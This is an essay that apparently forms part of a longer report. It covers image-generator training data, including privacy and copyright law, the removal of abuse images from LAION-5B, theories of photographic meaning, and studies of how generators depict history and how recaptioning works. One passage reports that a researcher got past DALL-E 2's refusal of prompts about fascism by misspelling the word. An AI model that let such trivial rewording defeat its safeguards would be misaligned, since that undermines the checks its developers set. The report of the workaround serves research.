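### Does "publicly available" mean free to use?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public information, though companies that scrape the web often argue that this is all they use. A recognisable face is personal data even on a public page, and an organisation needs a legal basis to process it. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but this would not apply to a leaked medical photograph.

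California's privacy law exempts "publicly available" information, which includes government records, material from widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. The exemption does not cover information that someone shared with a restricted audience. Oregon has a similar exemption.

The auditors argue that a company cannot claim this exemption for CommonPool as a whole. To reasonably believe that people made their own information public, it would need to know who posted each item and for what audience. CommonPool's software did not record this, and nobody looked at the individual image-text pairs, so a company would have no basis for distinguishing a public announcement from a leaked file.

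The argument is strong against a blanket exemption but weaker when applied to individual pictures. The media part of the exemption does not depend on what the person in the picture intended, and the auditors accept that some of CommonPool probably qualifies. The platform photograph might be exempt in California because a newspaper published it, but the GDPR would still protect the woman's recognisable face.

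Even without an exemption, California's law might not apply to the people who built the dataset. It covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which would probably exclude an academic or non-profit group but include a large company that trained a model on the data. The GDPR also makes some allowances for research, subject to safeguards. The auditors' conclusions are legal analysis and don't have the force of a court ruling.

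They want US states to remove indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption unless a company can show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse. Companies would also have to document each source and explain why they considered it public. These records would preserve some of the context that CommonPool's and LAION's tables leave out.

### Abuse images and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that LAION-5B contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. According to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers used software to compare each picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, without viewing the pictures themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being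 ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed.

The commonly cited count of confirmed images is 1,008, or about one in 5.8 million entries. Auditing a random sample can't reliably find images that rare. Fingerprint matching worked because child protection organisations already had lists of known material.

The finding is about the dataset. The Observatory also states that models such as Stable Diffusion trained directly on abuse images, but it is less certain how many of these images any model trained on, because Stable Diffusion's developers used only subsets of LAION-5B.

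On 19 December, LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets for a safety review. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that the GDPR requires the immediate deletion of such material. It later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg a day before publication, and argued that researchers should warn an organisation first so that it can remove harmful material sooner.

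LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with 5.5 billion pairs, on 30 August 2024. To make it, LAION compared fingerprints of the original dataset's pictures and links with lists from Stanford, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and tens of millions of other entries that its explicit-content filters flagged as risky.

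LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is reasonable for material on the lists, but the comparison could not find abuse images that these organisations did not yet know about. LAION concluded that current filters cannot guarantee a clean dataset, and recommended that anyone who builds a dataset from web pictures obtain such lists before releasing it.

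### Why deleting a link leaves copies and models unchanged

When LAION deletes a picture's row from its table, people who already downloaded the table still have the old version, and they may have saved the picture too. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and the smaller datasets made from it, and nobody has a list of everyone who has a copy.

A trained model no longer uses the table, so deleting a picture's row does not reverse the changes that training made to the model's internal numbers. In rare cases, the model might still produce a near-copy of the picture. The reliable way to remove the picture's influence is to train the model again without it, which is very expensive for a large generator.

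| Action | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A website removes the picture | New downloads from that address fail | Copies on other websites, earlier downloads and trained models |
| LAION deletes the row | New copies of the table leave it out | Old tables, downloaded pictures and trained models |
| A developer deletes its copy of the picture | Later training no longer uses it | Models that the developer has already trained |
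| A developer withdraws a model | New users cannot get it from that source | Copies that people have already downloaded |

LAION asked users of the old dataset to clean their copies by switching to Re-LAION or by comparing the two tables and deleting entries missing from the new one, but it cannot check whether they have done so. Stanford's researchers recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That stopped new downloads from Runway's page but did not delete copies elsewhere.

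CommonPool has a similar problem with websites that withdraw permission. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, although all of them had worked two years earlier. About a third of the failures were dead links, and in another 19% the server refused access. One website, which supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool's pairs, had a login screen, and the auditors could not tell whether it had always been there. Even when a link stops working, the caption remains in CommonPool's table, and people who downloaded the picture earlier may still have it.

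Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. Common Crawl respects these requests, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many owners restricted AI scraping. CommonPool's download program obeys only requests attached to individual pictures, so a robots.txt file that blocks a whole site does not stop it.

Hugging Face also links to a tool that lets people search for their pictures and request removal. But people would only think to use it if they suspected their pictures were in the dataset, and many of the résumés went online before image generators were widely known.

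### What outsiders can still inspect

LAION-5B's makers presented their public search tool as a way for people to find their own pictures, but it could also help a stalker collect pictures of someone else. The public search page is now closed. Its code remains available, but few people have the copy of the data and the computers needed to run it.

As of June 2026, researchers could still apply for access to Re-LAION. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of the cleaned dataset required an account and contact details. The page showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month and listed 33 models as trained on the data. Some of those models must have been trained on an older version, because they were last updated in 2023 or early 2024, before Re-LAION existed.

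CommonPool's table is also public, though an auditor can no longer download every picture. Most commercial generators have no public dataset to inspect. The auditors worried that their work might make companies even more secretive by showing them the legal risks.

The Stanford researchers could check LAION-5B only because its links were public, which partly supports LAION's case for openness. But publication gave everyone the links to the abuse images and medical photographs, and LAION could not recall those links. Giving auditors restricted access before release would have avoided some of this harm.

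The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of their training data, even if they keep the data itself private. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and the website domains they scraped most heavily. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, and smaller companies can list fewer.

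The template does not require developers to list individual pictures, captions or page addresses. A summary could therefore show that a developer had used Re-LAION or scraped the newspaper's website, but not whether the developer had used the platform photograph. It would not have helped the artist find her medical pictures or let an auditor count hateful captions.

### Kneschke v. LAION

A German copyright case concerns whether LAION was allowed to download pictures to build LAION-5B. Robert Kneschke, a Berlin stock photographer, sued over a photograph that an agency was selling online. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded the agency's preview of the photograph to check whether the image matched its description. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a court press release that sets out the facts and earlier rulings.

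The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. The appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but found that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed it.

One exception permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to obtain information such as patterns and correlations. The court held that checking whether a picture matches its description counts as this kind of analysis. Copyright holders can opt out, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. The agency's website used ordinary language to prohibit automated access, and Kneschke had not shown that software could have interpreted the prohibition in 2021.

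The other exception covers scientific research by non-commercial organisations. The court accepted that building the dataset was research and that LAION qualified, even though companies can use the dataset. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes this exception as unrestricted, so an opt-out would not have stopped LAION from relying on it.

heise online's *AI Training* reports that the appeal court allowed Kneschke to take the case further. The Federal Court of Justice heard it on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerns only the making of the dataset, not any later training. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software had compared one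 picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

A win for Kneschke would give photographers more control, but it would do less for the people in their pictures. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, so a patient or a child would usually have to rely on privacy law.

In early December 2026, the appeal ruling of December 2025 was still the latest decision. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the Federal Court's decision. The court could also refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, because the German exceptions are based on an EU directive. That would delay a final judgment until the questions were answered.

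## Does lost context change what a generated image means?

Besides raising privacy and copyright concerns, some critics of image generators object to how training affects a picture's meaning. They draw on an older argument that a photograph has no fixed meaning apart from the words around it and the setting where people see it.

### Photographs and their captions

The French critic Roland Barthes worked this argument out in *Rhétorique de l'image* (1964), using an advertisement for Panzani pasta that shows packets, a tin and fresh vegetables spilling out of a string bag. Anyone who knows what a tomato is can read the literal picture, but it takes knowledge of a particular culture to associate the open bag with a trip to the market, or the colours with Italy. Barthes thought that Italians would hardly notice the Italian look.

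Barthes writes in *Rhetoric of the Image* (English translation, 1977) that every picture has a "floating chain" of possible meanings, and viewers pick some and ignore others. A caption narrows the choice, which he calls anchorage. It can identify what is shown, as when an advertisement labels a plateful of food "rice and tuna fish with mushrooms". It can also guide interpretation. Another advertisement showed a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which could suggest a poor harvest, but the words "as if from your own garden" made the fruit seem home-grown.

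The platform photograph's alt text names what is visible, while the newspaper's caption and article, which LAION did not keep, steered readers' interpretation. Barthes saw anchorage as a form of control and thought its main function was often ideological, so he would not have described this purely as a loss of truth. Viewers who lack the article are also free of whatever slant the newspaper gave the photograph.

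The American photographer and critic Allan Sekula (1982) argued more generally, in *On the Invention of Photographic Meaning*, that a photograph is an "incomplete" utterance, which people can read only with assumptions that the picture does not contain. In his example, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits gave a Bush woman a snapshot of her son. She could not make out any image until Herskovits pointed to the details.

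Sekula's *Reading An Archive* (1983) discusses the negatives of a commercial studio that photographed for both the coal company and miners' families in a Canadian mining town. Once the pictures are in one archive, its owner can put them to new uses. Sekula treats this as both a kind of freedom for the pictures and a loss of context. The description would fit LAION-5B well, except that a studio's archive may still have order books recording who commissioned the pictures.

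This older argument does not directly extend to generated images, because Barthes and Sekula wrote about photographs that somebody looks at. A generated image also reaches viewers with a title, a page and a purpose, and if context fixes meaning, this new context should fix the image's meaning. The lost context of the training photographs would matter to viewers only if they knew about it or if its loss changed something they could see. Salvaggio's objection is therefore mainly a moral one about what people owe to those in the photographs.

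### The argument about trauma collages

In the Cybernetic Forests essay that began with the "archive" search, Salvaggio calls generated pictures "trauma collages". The essay does not set out its argument in steps, but it can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Photographs of atrocities help people remember the victims, so anyone who uses them owes care to the people in them.
2. Training neglects this duty, because it treats the photographs only as visual patterns.
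3. Those patterns go into the pictures that the generator makes.
4. Such pictures therefore wrong the people in the photographs, even if no viewer could recognise them.

The first premise is plausible for some of the photographs Salvaggio has in mind. He names Emmett Till, a Black teenager whom white men murdered in Mississippi in 1955. Till's mother let the press photograph his body because she wanted the public to see what the killers had done. Someone who used that photograph only to study the texture of skin would ignore the reason it exists. Salvaggio also mentions Auschwitz, the Abu Ghraib prison and children killed in Rwanda. He does not cite specific dataset entries for these, although a collection of billions of web pictures very probably has some.

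For the third premise, Salvaggio writes that victims and perpetrators of the Holocaust are "fused into new, shared bodies". This claim goes beyond the evidence, because no test has connected photographs of either group to the figure in the Midjourney picture.

#### "The Crying Child"

Salvaggio's *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 3* takes an example from Temi Odumosu's 2020 paper *The Crying Child*. In 1910 Axel Ovesen, a military officer who ran a photography business, photographed a small Black child on St. Croix, then a Danish colony in the Caribbean. The child stands alone, barefoot and crying. The picture circulated as a postcard with a title meaning "the grumpy one", and Danish colonists put it in their albums. The Royal Danish Library later digitised it.

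Odumosu objects to displaying the photograph without explanation. According to *Sensitivity and Access* (Dentler, Jaillant and colleagues, 2024), Odumosu's paper proposes an "ethics of care", in which libraries would add information to help people confront such pictures, especially people from the communities the pictures came from.

The example suggests that a picture's original context does not always protect the person in it. The postcard's title was part of that context, and it turned a child's distress into a joke. A dataset that kept the title would repeat the joke. Salvaggio similarly writes that pairing such a picture with its existing label extends colonial power over it. The context that would help came a century later, from Odumosu's research. Salvaggio does not establish that any generator was trained on this photograph, so the example illustrates a risk.

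#### The stereoview

A stereoview is a card with two photographs of one scene, taken from slightly different positions. They merge into a single picture with depth when seen through a viewer. During the American occupation of the Philippines, which began in 1899, publishers sold stereoviews of the war as novelties, including some of Filipino men dying in fields. The captions called the American cause just and understated the number of civilian deaths.

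Salvaggio asked Midjourney for "Stereograms, 1900". Many of the results lacked the usual pair of pictures, but they resembled scenes from occupied lands. When he used the word "stereoview" without a date, he got similar scenery with hardly any people. He concludes that a colonial way of looking has entered the generator through the word for a photographic format.

That is possible, but publishers also sold stereoviews of cities, waterfalls and comic scenes, and the date 1900 in the prompt could account for some of the imagery. Salvaggio gives no counts and calls his method loose and intuitive. A fairer test would generate many images from "stereoview, 1900" and the same number from "photograph, 1900", then have people sort them without knowing the prompts.

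If Salvaggio is right about the stereoviews, he overstated the second premise when he wrote in the earlier essay that training completely severs pictures from their meaning. A generator that connects a photographic format with colonial conquest has kept part of that history, though without a record of who photographed whom or why.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the originals survive. The newspaper's page still has its article, and the Danish library still has the postcard. Salvaggio accepts this in both essays. The reply defeats his claim that treating pictures as data erases their significance, because people can still go to the archive. But it doesn't refute his first two premises, because a person can mistreat a photograph without damaging it, as the colonists did when they sent the postcard as a joke.

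The reply also depends on archives surviving. *Synthetic archives* (2025), a short piece from DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, reports the media scholar Roland Meyer's warning that historical image archives are under threat just as AI is producing synthetic pasts on a massive scale. The piece refers to deletion campaigns in the United States. Each deleted archive makes it harder to check a generated picture against a real one, although generators did not cause those campaigns.

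People also learn from pictures without knowing where they came from. A painting student may use a book of photographs to study how grief changes a face, and skip the captions. Few would say that the student wrongs anyone. This is an objection to the second premise, that treating a photograph as a visual pattern neglects a duty.

Salvaggio used to work in much the same way. As a collage artist he sorted pictures into folders by appearance, so that an orange went under "fruits", "round" and the colour orange. But he argues that an artist, unlike software, can stop and think about a source, and says he would never use pictures of colonised people to express himself. He adds that being able to automate an action does not give anyone the right to automate it. Software cannot decline to learn from a photograph, but the developers who choose the training data can leave it out, so any duty here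 falls on them.

Work on colonial archives also supports the reply. For the EyCon project, Dentler and colleagues assembled photographs of colonial conflicts from 1880 to 1918. They retrained a program that finds similar-looking pictures and combined it with one that processes the captions, keeping each picture linked to its text. They wanted to help researchers find material that poor cataloguing had hidden. They argue that such tools could suggest missing context, and that an archive which digitises only harmless pictures gives a falsely clean account of colonialism. They had not tested the tool at scale, but they turned photographs of violence into numbers to help people remember that violence. The second premise therefore has to be about the purpose of the calculation and the care people take, since the calculation itself cannot be what is wrong.

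One objection to the third premise is that a single photograph's influence may be negligible. In *Platform Realism*, Meyer writes that millions of pictures each contribute "only a tiny fraction" to a generated picture of a sunny park. He also says that image synthesis is completely different from collage, because the model no longer has the training pictures when it generates. Dai and Gifford removed one training picture at a time, and their results support him for large datasets.

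Heavily duplicated photographs are an important exception, and the most famous atrocity photographs are probably among the most copied on the web. The reply is still strong for an ordinary portrait of an unknown victim. Salvaggio could answer that the wrong lies in the training rather than the output. But then the wrong would be the same even if the developer deleted the model before it made any pictures, and "collage" would be a misleading name for that wrong.

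Finally, Salvaggio himself raises the objection in Cybernetic Forests that a harm nobody can perceive may be no harm. He asks whether anything has been erased if photographs get their meaning from people and people see no trace of the victims in a generated picture. He answers that much of what people care about exists only in the imagination. He cites Benedict Anderson's idea that a nation is an imagined community, in which newspaper readers picture themselves among others reading the same news.

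This answer shows that harm need not be physical. It is less convincing about harms that nobody imagines, because Anderson's readers do think of one another. A better defence separates harming people from wronging them. If hospital staff pass round a dead patient's photograph as a joke, most people would say they have wronged the patient, even if the family never finds out. An unseen wrong is therefore possible, so the objection alone does not refute the argument.

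But the hospital staff know whom they are mocking, while someone who asks a generator for a birthday card has no practical way of knowing whose photographs were in the training data. The argument works best against developers who collect atrocity photographs without considering what they owe the people in them. It is much weaker support for the claim that each generated picture wrongs those people.

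### How generators picture the past

Mixed sources can also change what a generated picture looks like. In 2022 the photographer Boris Eldagsen made *Pseudomnesia*, a series of generated pictures in what he calls the visual language of the 1940s. Meyer suggests that this look may come from documentary photographs from the decade, staged magazine illustrations, film noir stills, Hollywood films of the 1980s, album covers and video games. Some of these sources date from the 1940s, and others show how later artists imagined the decade.

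Meyer calls the result "pastness," a word he borrows from the literary theorist Fredric Jameson. He means a general feeling of a period, with no connection to particular events. His list is an informed guess, since he did not trace Eldagsen's pictures to their sources. It still describes a likely effect of captions that record a picture's style but not whether the picture is a document or a re-creation.

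In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, Offert (2023) tested how two OpenAI models handle history. DALL-E 2 refused prompts about fascism, so he misspelled the word and asked for a colour photograph of a "facist" parade in 1935. Although he hadn't asked for it, the picture had the strong reds and muted browns of early Kodachrome slide film. In further tests with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, he found it hard to get a colour photograph of such a parade that looked as if it was taken today. He jokes that these models show the recent past in black and white and the distant past as marble.

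Offert concludes that if generators can show fascism only in old photographic styles, their images suggest that it belongs safely to the past. This is his interpretation, and he did not study viewers. He also notes that people have the same difficulty, because they too know the 1930s mainly from old pictures.

His prompts for specific events gave more obvious errors. "Tank Man, 1989" refers to the photograph of a lone protester in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. DALL-E 2 produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank. The picture fits the words "tank" and "man", but shows military pride instead of defiance. Missing context may have caused the error, but so may OpenAI's filters, which removed political material from what the system would show.

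CLIP did better when Offert used it to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "images of the Holocaust." It returned some US Army photographs with a real connection to the subject, along with a photograph of several pairs of shoes, a photograph of volcanic lava, and a photograph from the set of a war film. All of them were black and white. Offert thinks these results show a command of the visual metaphors of Holocaust memory. CLIP had kept those associations through training, but whether a photograph was a record or a re-creation had little effect on the results.

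### A test with 30,000 pictures

Offert's examples are few and come from models of 2021 and 2022. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) ran a much larger test on three newer generators: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and combined one of 100 activities common to many eras, such as farming or listening to music, with one of ten periods (the 17th to 21st centuries and five decades of the 20th). They generated ten pictures per prompt with each model, 30,000 in all.

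#### Default styles

None of the prompts mentioned a style. To find out which styles the generators used anyway, the researchers trained a classifier on artworks and photographs. It was right for 89% of its test pictures. For each model m and period t they then calculated

D(m, t) = maxₛ P(s | m, t),

the share of pictures in the most common style s. The table gives some of the results.

| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL |
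|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% |
| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% |
| 1930s | Black-and-white photograph, 77% | Black-and-white photograph, 79% | Black-and-white photograph, 73% |
| 1970s | Colour photograph, 91% | Colour photograph, 85% | No clear favourite |
| 21st century | Colour photograph, 84% | Colour photograph, 94% | Illustration, 83% |

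The generators mostly depicted each period in the media in which its pictures survive. This confirms Offert's observation with newer models and more data. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić point out that this default is not a factual error, but it can reinforce fixed ideas about how a period should look. It can also make an invented scene resemble a historical source. A user who asks for a person farming in the 17th century gets an image that could pass for an engraving from that time.

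The researchers then asked SDXL for photorealistic pictures and discouraged black and white. For the 17th century, the share of engravings fell only from 93% to 83%. For the 1930s, paintings replaced black-and-white images and made up 51% of the results, although the researchers had asked for photorealism.

#### Anachronisms

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić looked for objects from the wrong period by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggest possible anachronisms for each prompt and write yes-or-no questions about them. Three models that can interpret pictures answered the questions, and the majority answer counted. The anachronisms included headphones in pictures of the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. SD3 produced the most, with anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of its 1930s pictures.

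These rates are rough. In a check on 1,800 SD3 pictures, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators 75% of the time. If the annotators saw an anachronism in a quarter of the pictures, a program that never reported one would also match them 75% of the time. The individual examples are more reliable, because an anachronism such as a laptop is easy to see in the picture.

Audio devices nearly always appeared in the pictures when GPT-4o had proposed them as a possible mistake. The researchers think this is because the models respond more to the activity than to the date. Web captions could produce this effect, because most photographs of people listening to music are recent and few captions give the year. A generator would then learn to connect music with headphones but have little reason to connect headphones with a particular period. The study did not examine the training data,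 so this remains a hypothesis.

#### Who appears in the past

The researchers used face-analysis software to estimate the gender and race of the people in the pictures. They compared each group's share P with a share E that GPT-4o considered plausible for the activity and period:

over-representation = max(0, P − E).

As an invented example, if 70% of the people cooking in a set of pictures were men and GPT-4o predicted 30%, men would be over-represented by 40 percentage points. FLUX.1 over-represented men by this measure in scenes of cooking and dining. In scenes of education set in the 17th and 18th centuries, it showed more women than men, although GPT-4o predicted mostly men. All three models generally showed more white people than GPT-4o predicted, but the gap narrowed towards the present.

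De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić stress that GPT-4o's estimates are not historical records. They checked the estimates for gender and continents, but not race, against published statistics on education, agriculture and work since the 19th century, and found an average error of 4.64 points. The prompts also didn't name a country. Most farmers in the 17th century lived in Asia, so the right answer depends on whether "a person" means anyone in the world or someone in, say, France. The results for gender are therefore more informative than those for race, but a historian can't use either to measure how far a picture departs from the facts.

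### Generated pictures presented as records

Eldagsen won a prize in a photography competition in 2023 with a picture from *Pseudomnesia*, then withdrew it and revealed how he had made it. This changed what viewers knew, but not the picture or the generator's training data. While viewers took it for a photograph, it seemed to show two people who had once stood before a camera. Afterwards, it showed people who had never existed. Barthes and Sekula's argument applies directly to this case, because the context that mattered was the one in which people saw the picture.

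In October 2023, Adobe was selling a generated stock image titled "Palestinian Refugee", which Cybernetic Forests reproduces. Adobe's stock library also had generated pictures of bombs and debris from the conflict. Salvaggio argues that such pictures make real documents seem less valuable and less real. He uses the case to answer the objection about unseen harm, since here the harm would happen in public.

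The example shows real harm but gives poor support to the trauma-collage argument, because an agency could cause the same confusion by photographing an actor in a tent, without using any refugee's picture. A publisher who runs the generated image with a news report misleads readers about what a camera recorded, regardless of what the generator was trained on. Salvaggio's broader claim that such pictures weaken trust in real ones is plausible, but he offers no measurements of this effect.

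Invented photographs of the Holocaust do similar damage. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the former camp in Poland, warned the public about Facebook pages that were posting AI-generated portraits as pictures of the camp's victims. Real portraits of prisoners are evidence that particular people were there. An invented portrait gives viewers a false memory, and once they learn the portrait is fake, they may begin to doubt the real ones.

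Google's Gemini had a different problem in early 2024, when it generated Black Nazi soldiers, Asian Vikings and female popes. Google suspended the image feature. Meyer attributes the pictures to Google's software, which added requests for diversity to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures were historically wrong, but neither the training data nor anyone's dishonesty explains them.

To separate these cases, it helps to ask whether different training data would solve the problem and whether an honest label on the picture would.

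| Problem | Would different training data solve it? | Would an honest label solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocity photographs in the training data | Yes, if developers left them out | No |
| A smartphone in a scene from the 1950s | Possibly | Only in part, because the scene would still be wrong |
| Black Nazi soldiers from Gemini | No, because the cause was a hidden change to the prompt | Only in part, for the same reason |
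| A generated refugee in a news report | No | Mostly |
| Invented portraits of Holocaust victims | No | It would end the deception, though many people would still object |

A label identifying a stock image as AI-generated helps viewers only while it stays with the image. A buyer can publish the image without the label, and other websites can copy it from there. Meyer notes that synthetic images have already entered the training data of later models. If a crawler found the generated image of a refugee with "Palestinian Refugee" as its alt text, nothing in the resulting dataset entry would distinguish the image from a press photograph.

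## Can better captions restore the context?

Many developers now use a model to write a new caption for each picture, a practice known as recaptioning, and no longer train image generators mainly on web captions. The new caption is usually longer and fits the picture better, but it may omit where the picture came from.

Suppose the line printed under the platform photograph read "Kestrov, 3 May 1999: a woman waits for one of the last trains out. Photo: J. Lind". LAION did not collect that line. The town and the photographer are invented, like the woman. A model given the photograph may describe her coat and the weather, which the alt text left out, but it cannot get the date or the photographer's name from the image.

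### Describing a picture and explaining it

*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptions, which replace a picture the reader can't see, from printed captions, which add information to a picture the reader can see. In its example from Wikipedia, the alt text mentions bunches of bananas in a grocery store, while the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market. Dataset builders call both "captions".

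Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia pictures that had both a caption and a description. The captions contained more proper nouns, such as the names of cities, and the descriptions contained more adjectives and common nouns. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that proper nouns make up 20% of captions in the New York Times and are absent from MS-COCO, whose annotators saw only the pictures.

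The boundary between description and context is not strict. Research with blind and partially sighted readers suggests that a description of politicians in a news article should name them, but someone has to supply the names. For the platform photograph, a description covers the woman, the suitcase and the platform. The printed caption adds where and when the photograph was taken and who took it, and the article explains why the woman is leaving, but neither gives her name.

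### Recaptioning for DALL-E 3

OpenAI recaptioned the training pictures for DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, gives examples of the web text they wanted to replace. A picture of a quilt with an iron on it had the alt text "is he finished...just about!", and one of a bathtub had the address of a plumbing shop.

Their captioner is a language model that predicts a caption one word at a time. Training adjusts it to maximise

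L = Σ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, F(x)),

where tⱼ is the next word, t₁ to tⱼ₋₁ are the words before it, and F(x) is the picture's CLIP embedding. The web page does not appear in the formula. If the newspaper and a luggage shop published the same file, the captioner would have no reason to describe the two copies differently.

Betker and colleagues trained one captioning model to write short captions about the main subject and another to write long captions that also describe the background, colours, style and any visible text. They then trained three image generators on the same pictures. One used only web captions, one used 95% short new captions, and one used 95% long new captions. They scored 50,000 images from each generator by the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. The new captions helped slightly when the prompts were web captions, and much more when the prompts were long descriptions.

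CLIP similarity is a limited measure of a text's quality. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) cites evidence that these scores do not match how either sighted or blind readers rate alt text. CLIP similarity is better suited to checking whether a generated picture contains what the prompt describes, which is how OpenAI used it.

On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a vision-language model judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49.0% of DALL-E 2's. Betker and colleagues warn against attributing this gap to the captions alone, because DALL-E 3 has many other improvements. They also had GPT-4 expand the prompts, since a generator trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, and this raised DALL-E 3's score to 81.0%.

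The captioner sometimes invented facts. Given a botanical drawing, it often made up the plant's species, even when the correct name was written in the drawing. It also invented or left out bird species, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable when users asked for such specific things. For another picture, the short caption describes a jar of rhubarb liqueur, while the long one describes pieces of rhubarb about to be pickled, and the alt text, "23 (19 of 30) 1200", doesn't show which is correct.

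For the platform photograph, this method might produce:

"A woman in a dark coat stands on a railway platform beside a brown suitcase. Other passengers wait behind her under a grey sky, giving the scene a nostalgic feel."

The new caption adds the coat, the other passengers and the sky. It drops "archive photo", the only sign of the picture's age, and "nostalgic" is a poor word for an evacuation. OpenAI kept 5% web captions in the mix, so training would still pair the photograph with its original seven-word caption about one time in 20.

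### What 1.3 billion new captions left out

Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, repeated the process openly. They recaptioned about 1.3 billion images from a filtered part of CommonPool to create Recap-DataComp-1B. They instructed the model only to write a detailed and descriptive caption. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49, but some of their own examples lost information from the original captions.

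| Web caption | What the new caption describes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Western Kingbird | A small grey and yellow bird on a branch | The species |
| siesta key florida picture | A busy beach with umbrellas | The place |
| Eldora Speedway (OH) 6/8 | Race cars on a dirt track | The track and the date |
| Moyie BC railway | A yellow train beside water | The place |

GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, gave the new captions an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the old ones. It rated them on quality, fluency and fit with the picture, so a caption could score well without naming the bird.

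The loss of names may have hurt the CLIP-type models that Li and colleagues trained. A model trained on the web captions classified 69.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 36.0% for one trained only on the new captions. Many of ImageNet's categories are animal species and dog breeds, which the new captions often don't name. But missing names cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still only 43.3% when the researchers kept every name by joining each web caption to its new one. Training on long captions seems to prepare a model poorly for a test with short labels. Using the web caption 80% of the time and the new one 20% of the time gave 69.2%, and the model also became better at matching pictures with sentences.

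Image generators benefited more clearly. Li and colleagues trained small generators on different mixtures of web and new captions, then prompted them with long descriptions of MS-COCO pictures. GPT-4V rated the results 1.40 on average for the generator trained on web captions and 2.53 for the one trained on new captions. With MS-COCO's ordinary short captions as prompts, the CLIP score hardly differed (28.9 and 29.2), and the generator trained on new captions did worse on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. The new captions therefore mostly helped the generator follow long prompts written in the same style as its training text.

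### Does recaptioning separate the meanings of a word?

Recaptioning can help when a word's meanings look different. A captioner would describe one "puma" picture as a large cat on a rock and another as a running shoe. It would likewise describe pictures captioned "archive" as shelves, soldiers or actors, and a generator trained on the new captions would be less likely to associate the soldiers with the word.

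Recaptioning can do harm when images with different meanings look alike. Suppose a still from a film about an evacuation had the web caption "film still, woman at station". A captioner might describe it in almost the same words as the platform photograph and leave out "film", the one word that distinguished them.

PixArt Alpha, one of the generators that Kaskov and colleagues tested on ambiguous words, was trained on recaptioned pictures but still mixed meanings about as often as the other models. This is weak evidence about recaptioning, because nobody compared PixArt Alpha with an otherwise identical model trained on web captions.

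### Captioners that read more than the picture

Some developers now give the captioner text from the web page. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) included the page's title and the picture's alt text in the prompts for a main set of 1 billion captions. The prompts also contained instructions to use both as a guide and to leave out anything the captioner could not tell with certainty.

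If the newspaper's article were titled "Ten years since the evacuation of Kestrov", the new caption might be "A woman with a suitcase stands on a station platform in Kestrov during the evacuation". This caption restores the place and the event. But the same article might include a recent picture of the rebuilt station, and a captioner that relied on the title could wrongly date that picture to 1999.

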